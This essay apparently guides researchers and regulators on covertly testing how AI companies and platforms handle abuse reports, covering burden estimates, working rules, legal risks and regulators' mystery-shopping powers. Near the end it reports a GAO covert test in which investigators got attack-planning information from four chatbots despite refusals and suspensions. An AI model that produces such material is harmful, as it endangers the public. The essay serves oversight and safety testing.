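The researchers chose X partly because its paid staff would review the pictures, whereas on Reddit that work would have fallen to unpaid volunteers. They estimated that their 25 copyright notices added about 0.017 percent to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

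The team hoped that the study would help survivors by making moderation more transparent and pushing platforms to do more about fake nudes. It also acknowledged that the models that produce such pictures are often trained on photos of people who did not consent, so using one draws on an existing injustice even when the woman in the new picture does not exist. The researchers concluded that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

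That conclusion seems reasonable. Knowing about the gap between X's two forms helps people decide which one to fill in, and an announced test would probably not have revealed it. But the estimate of the burden counts only notices. It leaves out the 25 nudity reports and the strain of looking at the pictures.

### Why companies guard against false reports

People other than testers also send companies reports under false pretences. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a few accounts, mostly operating in Vietnamese, that used the company's models to draft complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese media outlets on Facebook and YouTube. The drafts were short and generic, stating that a video broke the rules without explaining how. OpenAI banned the accounts. It could not tell whether anyone had sent the complaints, and the posts it found were still online.

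People send complaints like these to get a platform to silence someone. A language model makes this easier because it can word each complaint differently. A careful covert test looks much the same to the company, because it also uses new email accounts, invented people and several versions of one text. A company that discovers a test may start asking for identification or give less weight to reports from unknown addresses. Either change would hurt a real victim who writes only once.

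In an honest test, the reported content breaks the rules and the reported account belongs to the testers, so nobody else loses a post or an account. If testers instead report public items made by real users, those users can lose posts or accounts, so the testers need to be especially sure that each item breaks the rules.

### Estimating the burden

Before sending any reports, a tester can estimate the staff time they will take by multiplying the number of reports by the minutes needed to review each one. If the reviewers are busy all day and take reports in order, dividing that time by the number of reviewers gives the extra wait for people whose reports come next.

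All the numbers in this example are invented. The company has a general queue and a small specialist queue for intimate images, and each reviewer works eight hours a day.

| | General queue | Intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 25 | 2 |
| Real reports a day | 2,000 | 40 |
| Minutes per report | 6 | 24 |
| Test reports | 80 | 10 |
| Staff time used | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Extra wait if all arrive at once | 19 minutes | 2 hours |
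| Extra wait if spread evenly over 10 days | 2 minutes a day | 12 minutes a day |

The smaller test causes the longer delay, and it delays people who urgently need a picture taken down. A tester should therefore compare the number of reports she sends with the number the same queue receives over the same days. The Michigan team's figure looks less tiny on this basis. At 150,000 copyright notices a year, X would receive about 410 a day. If the team's 25 notices arrived over two days, they made up about 3 percent of the total for those days.

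The time each report takes is harder to guess, and the wording can change it a lot. A website owner might answer a friendly question about privacy in five minutes but pay a lawyer to look at one that sets a deadline. In a paired test, the tester should estimate more time for messages that cite a law.

Medical researchers have limited how much staff time their tests take. The plan for the *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of PaTients with Stroke (RECEPTS) study* allowed ten test calls to each doctors' practice over three months, each lasting at most two minutes, for a maximum of 20 minutes per practice. A test of one AI company can't spread its reports over many organisations, so the total time they take matters more.

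### Working rules

1. Have someone outside the team review the full plan before the first report goes out. The Minnesota researchers asked their board only after they had sent the patches. The reviewer should see the exact messages and check that they contain nothing on the list of content never to stage.
2. Set a cap. The federal rules give no number, but 1 percent of the relevant queue's daily volume seems a reasonable ceiling. In the invented company, that would allow 20 reports a day in the general queue and about two per five-day week in the specialist one. If the company publishes no volume, assume that the queue is small and send no more than one report a day.
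3. Stop if a report escalates. The triggers in Judith's case suit any test, and a transfer to an emergency team should count as well. The tester should then reveal the test at once and hold back the remaining reports. One team member should be reachable whenever a report is open. The team should also pause if a real crisis, such as a shooting linked to a chatbot user, is likely to keep the reviewers busy.
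4. Withdraw each report as soon as the team has recorded what it needs. Leaving 80 finished reports open until the end of the study could waste hours of work.
5. Debrief the company after the last report closes. Researchers did this for *The Quality of Counselling for Oral Emergency Contraceptive Pills*, informing every pharmacy about the study once it was over. An AI company should receive a list of the test reports and accounts, the reason for the test and a chance to respond before publication.
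6. Protect the staff during the debriefing too. Guidance from the University of Pittsburgh allows a board to decide against debriefing if it would itself cause an unreasonable risk of harm. A case number lets a company look up who handled a report, and the tester can't prevent that. She can ask the company in writing not to use the results to discipline anyone, and withhold the list until it agrees, provided that every report is already closed.
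7. Never name individual staff. The reply that Doe received was signed with a first name, and a tester who quotes a similar reply should remove it. For *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, the researchers identified clinics by number and destroyed the sheet that linked the numbers to addresses. A tester can do the same with the names of support agents once she has finished matching replies to reports.

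## What the law lets researchers do

A covert test can pass an ethics review and still break a company's terms of service, usually resulting in a closed account. Testers take a much bigger risk if they sign a false legal statement, trigger a police response or handle child abuse imagery. Courts have said little about covert tests of reporting systems, so testers have to rely on cases about job websites, housing and data collection.

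### Opening an account under a false name

OpenAI's terms of use require accurate registration details, and most large online services have a similar rule. CCDH probably broke OpenAI's terms when it registered as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old, before it reported anything.

A company can enforce this rule by closing the account, without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, who were collecting political adverts through a browser extension installed by volunteers. That summer the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's feed because it feared that Facebook would sue. Neither project depended on invented people, so a tester who uses them is unlikely to be treated more leniently. Saving every message outside the account as it arrives would preserve the record if the tester loses access partway through.

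The company could also sue for breach of contract. It would usually have to prove a loss to win more than a token sum, and a few reports take up only some staff time. A suit over the false name alone therefore seems unlikely.

### When a false account could be a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. For years researchers feared that prosecutors would apply those words to anyone who broke a website's terms of service.

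Computer scientists wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and employers, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms, so they went to court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. decided that breaking a public website's terms would not make their study a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He dismissed the case because they no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts do not have to follow his decision.

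The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Although his purpose was forbidden, the court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It did not decide whether a written rule can ever make access unauthorised, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

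The US Department of Justice has since given federal prosecutors clearer instructions. *9-48.000*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, tells them not to bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of a service that is open to the public. Its examples include "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" and using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits them. Posing as an invented user of a chatbot seems very similar to these examples.

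The policy has limits that matter to a tester:

- It no longer helps once the company has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the tester has received and understood. A suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, but she should take advice before opening another account after either.
- It allows prosecution of someone who may use only her own account and gets into another person's. Testers can safely log in to both sides of a staged report if they own both accounts. A real victim who helps them should download her own messages and pass them on, and keep her password to herself.
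- It tells prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research, but defines this as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". A slow complaints desk is neither, so most tests of report handling would have to rely on the part about terms of service.
- It gives defendants no right that they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who have computer-crime laws of their own.

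Companies can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) that the DOJ's policy doesn't prevent this. A company generally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which would be difficult if a researcher had submitted only 20 web forms.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has long lacked a general defence for research, so a British tester has less written reassurance than an American one. Still, a company that lets anyone open an account has authorised a great deal of access, and a tester who gives an invented name but does nothing else wrong seems unlikely to be prosecuted.

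The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to criminalise intentional access "without right" when someone gets past a security measure. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. Countries may adopt stricter rules, so a tester in Dublin should also check Irish law.

### Signing a copyright notice

The name on a report carries more legal risk when the form includes a legal declaration. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a takedown notice needs a signature, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and a statement that the information is accurate. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright can owe damages and legal fees to those she harms,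 including the platform.

The Michigan researchers sent X 25 such notices in the names of invented women. An image generator had made the pictures, and US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so it is doubtful that anyone owned the rights. The reported accounts belonged to the team, so only X was likely to have a claim, and it had lost perhaps a few hours of staff time. X does not appear to have sued. But a prosecutor would not need to show that X lost money, and the small risk of a perjury charge is a good reason not to copy this part of the study.

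A volunteer could truthfully sign as the copyright owner of a photograph she took herself. But if a colleague posts it with her permission, his copy is probably not an infringement, and posting it without her permission would infringe her copyright.

### Requests to remove intimate images

Agreement causes the same problem here. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what a valid request under the US Take It Down Act must contain:

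1. The signature of the person in the image, or of someone authorised to act for her.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
3. A brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual.
4. Contact details.

The person must be an identifiable individual whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature appears in the image. An invented woman does not meet this requirement. A volunteer who agreed to the posting would, but she could not honestly make the third statement.

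Britain introduced a similar procedure on 29 June 2026. Under section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person reporting an intimate image must declare that they are its subject or act for the subject, and that the report is in good faith and true to the best of their knowledge. Platforms need systems designed to take the content down within 48 hours, unless they consider that it is not an intimate image shared without consent or that the person who reported it was not entitled to.

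A platform that ignored a request from an invented woman would therefore have a good defence under either law. Repeating the Michigan team's nudity reports could still show whether X reacts differently now, but could not establish that X had broken the 48-hour rule. To test compliance with that rule, researchers have to follow requests from real victims.

### False reports that reach the authorities

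A false report to a company can become a police matter even if the tester never contacts the police. In England and Wales, it is an offence to waste police time by knowingly making a false report "to any person" that suggests a crime has taken place or that someone is in danger. The maximum prison sentence is six months. If a tester told OpenAI that an invented stalker planned to kill her, and OpenAI called the police, she could have committed this offence.

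In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important to its work can carry up to five years in prison. A tester whose request to X failed should therefore not complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as though she were a victim, but she could tell the agency that she had run a test and what had happened.

Many US states also punish knowingly false reports of child abuse. A tester should never send an invented case to a child-protection hotline, including the CyberTipline, because its staff may pass the report to the police and spend time looking for a child who does not exist. Prosecutors are far more likely to take an interest in a false abuse report than in a false name on a chatbot account.

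### Unfounded notices in the EU

Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content are asked to confirm that they believe in good faith that their information and allegations are accurate and complete. If someone often submits manifestly unfounded notices, Article 23 requires an online platform, after a warning, to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

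A tester whose notices are all justified faces little risk under this article, but one who sends 20 invented complaints to see whether anybody reads them could lose access to the channel. A charity that let her use its name could lose access too, which would be worse because it may need the channel for real victims the following week.

Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so the accounts that publish the staged material could be suspended. A tester who posts an advert for counterfeit handbags in order to report it has still advertised counterfeits, even if the shop does not exist, and the brand's owner could object. Getting the owner's permission might make the advert lawful, which would spoil the test. An advert that is up for three weeks and visible only through a private link is unlikely to bring a lawsuit, but a lawyer should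 review the texts before anyone posts them.

### Why a true report is safer

In one report of impersonation, an invented woman complains that an invented man has copied her, and the tester hopes the company will look for him. In another, Judith Amsel reports an existing character that uses her real photo and claims to be her.

The invented report contains several statements that the tester knows are false. If the man's details happen to match a real person's, that person may have a claim for defamation. If the company spends money looking for him, it can point to a lie that caused the expense.

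The company has far less reason to complain about Judith's report. The content breaks the company's rule, she is the person in the photo, and the only account at risk belongs to Tom, who agreed to risk it. If the company sued, she could defend each sentence she wrote.

Judith did leave out that Tom had her permission. On a form like OpenAI's, which asks for complete information, a lawyer could argue that the omission makes the report misleading. A tester can reduce this risk by choosing a rule that applies whether or not the person agreed, as Judith did. The right decision is then the same with or without the missing fact. Testers should avoid any form that makes them declare that nobody gave consent.

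### Child abuse imagery

A tester's good intentions would weigh heavily with a prosecutor for most illegal content, but they protect her much less if she possesses sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues describe these as strict-liability cases, meaning that someone can be guilty whatever her purpose. That label is slightly too broad because US federal law punishes only knowing possession, but wanting to help is not a general excuse under that law either.

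Researchers in Britain cannot avoid this restriction by using computer-generated images. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child abuse images is already illegal. The law also prevents developers from checking their own products properly. As a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies "cannot identify when safeguards fail" because testing for such material is illegal or legally risky.

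The act therefore lets ministers make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers and set out who can test, on what conditions and for what fee. The defence can cover child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it expects the government to authorise only a few organisations.

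The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December. Nobody can rely on the defence until ministers make regulations and authorise a particular organisation.

Even authorisation under the act would not let an organisation freely test how a company handles reports. The act defines the permitted work as testing whether technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Activities "in connection with" such a test also count. A charity that found a fault in an image generator might therefore be able to send the developer its evidence, if its authorisation allowed this. Sending the same image through a public form to time the reply appears to fall outside the permitted work.

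Testers who report models on hosting sites face a related legal risk. The act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a model made or adapted to generate child abuse images. This part had apparently not come into force by early December 2026. A tester who suspects a model is of this kind should report the link and never download the file to check.

US federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. It exists for people who come across an image by accident, so it is a poor basis for a planned test. EU countries also criminalise possession, under a 2011 directive.

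If a tester unexpectedly finds child abuse material, she should stop, take no screenshot and send the link to the police or an official hotline. The FLARE-AI form from Longpre and colleagues has a question about such material at the first stage and directs people to the right authority before they can submit anything.

### Publishing criticism of a company

A company may sue testers over the results they publish, but US law makes such a case hard to win. The company usually has to prove that a statement about a matter of public concern was false. If the court treats the company as a public figure, as it well might with OpenAI or Meta, the company must also prove that the testers knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

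English law puts more of the burden on the critic. A business must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The critic must then prove that it was substantially true, or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest.

Careful wording therefore reduces legal risk. CCDH could document that OpenAI sent one email in two weeks, and a court would probably accept that statement. CCDH also wrote that "OpenAI fails to act", which would be harder to prove because the company may have acted without saying so.

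Companies have sometimes tried to avoid the rules on defamation by suing over how a critic gathered the information. In the 1990s two reporters from the American network ABC used false job histories to get work at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million. In 1999 an appeals court left it with $2, $1 for trespass and $1 for disloyalty to an employer. The court would not let Food Lion recover the cost of bad publicity without meeting the standard for defamation.

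### X Corp. v. CCDH

X relied on a similar idea when it sued CCDH in 2023 over research on hate speech. CCDH accepted the terms of service when it opened an account in 2019, according to the ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. Those terms prohibited scraping, which generally means extracting data from a website and copying it into a structured form. X said that CCDH had scraped posts and used them in misleading reports that drove advertisers away.

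Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, applying California's law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are suits meant to silence someone. The law lets a judge end a case early if the defendant shows that the suit targets speech on a public issue and the plaintiff then fails to show that it will probably win.

Goldman explains in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* that X failed at the second step because the only harm it could point to came from what CCDH had published, and X had not sued for defamation. According to the digital rights group EFF, the computer-crime claim failed too, because X had not adequately shown the kind of loss that the CFAA requires.

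X appealed. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute supported CCDH in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). According to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, their position is that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover damages for harm to its reputation.

The appeal court heard the case in autumn 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the ruling, so testers should not treat the matter as settled.

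Even if CCDH wins again, its victory will be of limited use to other researchers. Breyer did not rule that researchers may ignore terms of service. A company that could prove a direct cost, such as the cost of a security investigation into a set of false accounts, would have a stronger contract claim than X did. CCDH has also had to pay for more than three years of legal defence, and a small research team might have given up.

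Early dismissal has become less certain in the same region. Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025) describes an October 2025 ruling under which a defendant in federal court who loses a motion under California's law can no longer appeal immediately and may have to go through the rest of the case first.

The company may also sue in another country. X is suing Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. A California judge had blocked that suit, but the appeal court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The EU has its own directive against abusive lawsuits, which countries had to adopt by 7 May 2026. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early in cross-border cases, but a company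 with a plausible claim can still sue.

### What housing testers can do

American courts have long accepted testers as useful witnesses. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a property company told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available, but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court allowed Coleman to sue, although she had no intention of renting and may well have expected a lie, because the Fair Housing Act gave every person a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester could not sue on the same ground because he had received true information.

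The decision means only that a tester's disguise does not by itself prevent her from bringing a case. It does not protect her from being sued, and it depends on a specific right in the Fair Housing Act. No general US law gives people a right to a truthful or timely answer from an AI company's abuse desk. The Take It Down Act leaves enforcement against platforms to the FTC.

The Digital Services Act is closer to the housing law because it entitles people who submit a notice to a confirmation and a decision. Someone who sent a true notice and heard nothing could complain to the national regulator under Article 53. It is not yet clear how a regulator would treat a complainant who had staged the content, so she should disclose the staging when she complains.

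### Research policies and the proposed safe harbour

Several AI companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules. These promises suit a researcher who finds a way to read other users' chats, but they are poorly suited to covert reports because the policies typically prohibit social engineering (tricking staff). A tester should check a policy's scope before assuming it covers her.

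*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to go further by making two commitments. Companies would not sue over good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness, and they would not let their own staff alone decide which researchers get access. Independent reviewers could help make those decisions, so that a company could not close an account simply because it disliked the findings. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

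The proposal has influenced the debate more than the law. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI trustworthiness research from the rules against bypassing digital locks. This was partly because it thought researchers' main difficulties came from elsewhere, including terms of service. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential, and acknowledged that a better reporting form does not settle questions about researchers' liability.

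The 2024 proposal also concentrates on testing models. A useful version for testing how companies handle reports would have to let researchers use invented names and stage violations, while limiting the number of reports and requiring disclosure afterwards. A company could agree to this for a year without learning the test dates, which would remove most of the contract risk.

### Access to data under Article 40

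Researchers can answer some questions without a covert test. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data they request. This procedure opened on 29 October 2025.

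For ChatGPT's search service, designated in August 2026, Article 40 could eventually give researchers data that CCDH could not see, such as how many notices the company received and how long it took to respond to each one. The request would have to concern the designated service and a systemic risk, so it might not cover a complaint about a private chat. Article 40 also does not give researchers permission to create false accounts.

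A separate part of the article covers publicly accessible data and is open to nonprofit groups as well as universities. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Britain has no equivalent in operation that testers can rely on, although in 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create one.

### Legal risk by type of test

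The ratings assume a small test by people who follow the precautions on personas and staged content. A notice sent from Europe to an American company can still create liability in the United States.

| Test | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a form without submitting it | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Reporting a real chatbot answer under an invented name | Low: account ban, weak contract claim | Low: account ban; national law varies | Low: account ban; no clear research defence |
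| True report of a harmless staged violation | Low: account ban | Low: account ban | Low: account ban |
| Staged content that is itself illegal | Medium: depends on the content | Medium: possible suspension under Article 23 | Medium: depends on the content |
| Copyright notice in an invented name | High: perjury and damages | Medium: false declaration | Medium: false declaration |
| Intimate-image request for an invented person | Medium: false signed statement | Medium: unfounded notice | Medium: false declaration of truth |
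| Invented emergency or crime | High: false-report laws | High: national criminal law | High: wasting police time |
| Any use of child abuse imagery | Very high | Very high | Very high: no working exemption for testers yet |
| Publishing accurate results | Low chance of losing, high cost if sued | Medium: defamation law varies | Medium: critic must prove truth or another defence |

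## What public authorities can do

A consumer-protection officer can often use a false name without fearing a lawsuit. Her office can also order a company to hand over its records, and fine it if the records show a breach. Access to records may be the most useful of these powers for testing how a company handles reports. An authority could have asked OpenAI what happened to the 19 reports from Mimi that got no reply.

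Few bodies have every power that a full test would need.

| Body | False identity | Company records | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer-protection authority | Yes, for test purchases | Yes | Yes |
| EU market surveillance authority | Yes, for product samples | Yes | Yes |
| National regulator under the Digital Services Act | No express power in the act | Yes | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Used in practice | Yes | Through the courts, for some violations |
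| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Used in practice | Relies on AI companies to cooperate | No |
| Australian eSafety Commissioner | Not part of its notice powers | Yes | Through the courts |

### Buying under a cover identity

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* sets the minimum powers of national consumer authorities. Article 9 lets them make test purchases of goods or services, "where necessary, under a cover identity", and "inspect, observe, study, disassemble or test" what they bought. It also lets them demand documents from anyone, enter a company's premises and record its staff's explanations. Article 10 requires them to use these powers proportionately.

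If national law allows it, Article 7 lets an authority instruct a "designated body", which could be a consumer group, to gather evidence on its behalf. The other authorities involved must agree that the body is likely to do this at least as well as the authority would. A group instructed this way would have a legal basis for its work that CCDH lacked when it tested OpenAI on its own.

The regulation covers cross-border breaches of listed consumer laws. One of those laws, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, prohibits misleading claims that could change a consumer's decision about a product, including claims about complaint handling. A false promise to review users' reports could therefore break it. The directive fits a case like Doe's less well, because she was reporting someone else's use of ChatGPT, not choosing a product for herself.

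Market surveillance authorities check whether products on sale meet EU rules. Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets them "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and reverse-engineer the samples. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems by treating them as products. Authorities may use the sampling power remotely, so an officer can test a chatbot from her desk. The current text of Article 74 is on the European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*.

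The European Commission's AI Office may matter more for ChatGPT than any national authority, because the AI Act gives it a role where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026 and added Article 75a on the AI Office's supervisory and enforcement powers.

The AI Act has few rules about reports from the public, so an authority using a cover identity would have little to enforce. Authorities take samples to check whether a system complies with the act, and a slow answer to a complaint about harassment would not usually violate it.

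### Whether a purchase includes a complaint

Lawmakers wrote these powers with shops and factories in mind. No court appears to have decided whether they cover a covert report to an abuse desk, and the answer probably depends on the report.

Suppose an officer takes out a paid ChatGPT subscription under a cover name, gets an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules and reports it from the menu. The menu is part of the service she bought, so Article 9 seems to let her test it. If she uses a free account, the company can argue that she bought nothing. A British provision from 2008, *Power to make test purchases*, avoids this problem by also letting officers "enter into an agreement to secure the provision of a product". Accepting the terms of a free account looks like such an agreement.

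The text covers a report from someone without an account, like Doe's, less clearly, because the officer has neither bought nor agreed to anything. A power to take product samples is even harder to apply, because the people who handle complaints are not part of the product, and an officer who writes to them has not acquired a sample of anything.

Reporting an invented event raises a separate problem, because Article 9 lets an officer hide who she is but does not mention lying about what happened. If she reports a stalker who does not exist, she is doing something the article does not expressly allow. Judith Amsel's approach of reporting real content that breaks a rule is therefore safer for an authority too.

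Some authorities have relied on undercover testing without an express power to conduct it. The Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to request information, carry out inspections and conduct interviews, but does not mention cover identities. The Commission still relied on a mystery-shopping exercise in July 2025 for its preliminary finding under the act that the shopping site Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. That exercise looked at what shoppers could find on the site, which involves less deception than submitting a test complaint.

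Authorities may be unable to use a cover identity in practice even when the law clearly allows it. In *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), the Dutch Ministry of Finance told the Commission that Dutch authorities could not buy things online without the seller learning who they were. EU rules against money laundering require a payment to carry correct information about the payer, with no exception for inspectors. The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards and employees' own bank accounts, but found no lasting solution. Commission officials had suggested giving inspectors fake passports or identity cards, but the ministry thought this was neither proportionate nor feasible.

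The European Commission (2024) replied in August that the money-laundering rules do not stop countries from carrying out mystery shopping. It promised to use a review due by June 2027 to examine how the rules interact. Most reporting forms are free, so the problem would mainly affect tests that need a paid account or use a form that checks the reporter's identity.

### Regulators that already use mystery shoppers

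Financial regulators have used the method for years. In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority sent mystery shoppers on 231 visits to six banks and building societies to ask for investment advice. In about a quarter of the visits, the adviser gave unsuitable advice or failed to ask enough questions to know whether it was suitable. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Santander UK about £12.4 million in 2014 for failings that came to light after the exercise. The regulator learned where to look from the mystery shoppers, then used the bank's own files to find out how widespread the problem was.

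Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, has sent secret shoppers to phone and internet companies to check for misleading or aggressive sales tactics.

The FTC also works undercover. Federal rules require American funeral homes to tell anyone who phones what their services cost. In 2023 FTC staff called more than 250 funeral homes, and in January 2024 the agency sent warning letters to 39 of them. This comes close to a test of a reporting form, because the callers had a legal right to an answer without buying anything, much as a person who reports illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act has a right to a decision.

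In 2011, the US Department of Health and Human Services dropped its plan to phone doctors, but it has since made such calls compulsory. Under a rule it adopted in 2024, states must hire an independent organisation to run a yearly secret-shopper survey of the private health plans that provide Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The callers check whether a plan's list of doctors is accurate and how soon a patient can get an appointment. A routine visit to a family doctor must be available within 15 business days, and a plan passes if its doctors meet that limit at least 90 percent of the time. As adopted, the survey requirement takes effect in mid-2028.

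That rule would be a good model for AI companies. It sets the time limit and the pass mark in advance, and it prevents both the state and the plans from running the test. The 90 percent mark also allows for the occasional failures that even a well-run service will have. A similar rule for abuse reports could require companies to decide on nine out of ten reports within, say, 10 business days, and require a yearly covert test to check that they do.

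### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had previously tested the Wage and Hour Division with invented complaints. In spring 2026, GAO opened accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November 2026, found that all four platforms could produce information useful for planning a serious attack.

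Senator Maggie Hassan asked for the work, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO normally examines the government, so the project was unusual. Its covert test of the federal health insurance marketplace, described in HSToday's *GAO Undercover Investigation Finds Persistent Fraud Risks in Health Insurance Subsidy Program*, is more typical.

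GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes the procedure that its investigators followed in covert tests at that time:

1. Senior managers decide, case by case, whether the test is within GAO's authority.
2. Investigators write a plan, which usually includes invented identities. They make any false documents with equipment that the public can buy, so that the test shows what an ordinary criminal could do.
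3. Only trained investigators carry out the test. Auditors and analysts help with the planning.
4. If they find a serious and immediate danger to the public, they stop and alert the police or another law enforcement agency.
5. Afterwards they tell the organisation that it was tested, share the results and suggest remedies if necessary.

A university or a charity could take most of these steps equally well, but a private group could not take the first, because nobody can give it the authority of a public body.

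According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026 for its 2026 test and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. GAO ran one test per platform, had experts check the results and interviewed officials from all four companies. It published the findings under the labels A to D, so readers cannot match a result to a company.

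GAO reports that its investigators triggered the companies' safeguards, including refusals, removed information and suspended accounts. The companies are labeled anonymously, so readers cannot tell which ones suspended an account. GAO still got its results from every platform, so any suspensions did not stop the test.

This tested the companies' own detection, since nobody reported the accounts. GAO could have tested how companies handle reports by having a second investigator report the first, although it would have needed a much milder violation. It already had the other parts of such a test, since it controlled the accounts and spoke to the companies afterwards. Representatives of one company gave GAO their own breakdown of how the company's model had responded, which suggests that a company can find a tester's activity in its records when it wants to.

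All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. That objection has some force, because with one test per platform and two different scenarios, nobody can tell whether one company did worse or had a harder task. The objection doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed on all four platforms.

GAO cannot fine an AI company, so the next step depends on Congress. FedScoop expects Hassan to lead the Senate's homeland security committee when the Democrats take control.

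### Making companies answer questions

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gathered information from companies without testing them covertly. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the Online Safety Act 2021 lets the Commissioner order companies to report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. Companies that refuse can face civil penalties.

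On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent such notices to four services that offer AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). It asked them about July to September 2025 and published the answers in March 2026. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the number of reports worldwide that each company confirmed as breaches of its terms of service.

| Service | Child sexual exploitation | Pornography | Self-harm | Safety staff |
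|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 1,527 | 3,164 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 8 | 504 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | 47 | No rule in its terms | No rule in its terms | 0 |
| Nomi | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Outsiders could not have found these numbers by sending reports. Nomi had seven employees, none of them dedicated to safety. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports came from trusted flaggers, so either ordinary users reported nothing in that category or Chub AI confirmed none of their reports.

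This kind of statistic can mislead, because a company with fewer rules will tend to have fewer confirmed breaches. The blanks for Chub AI are an example. The company could not confirm that a self-harm report broke its terms, because the terms didn't specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm.

eSafety asked how many reports the companies had confirmed, so the table also doesn't show how many people had their reports turned down, which is the number a tester would most want. It doesn't show how long people waited, either. A company that confirmed 500 of 600 reports would look the same as one that confirmed 500 of 50,000.

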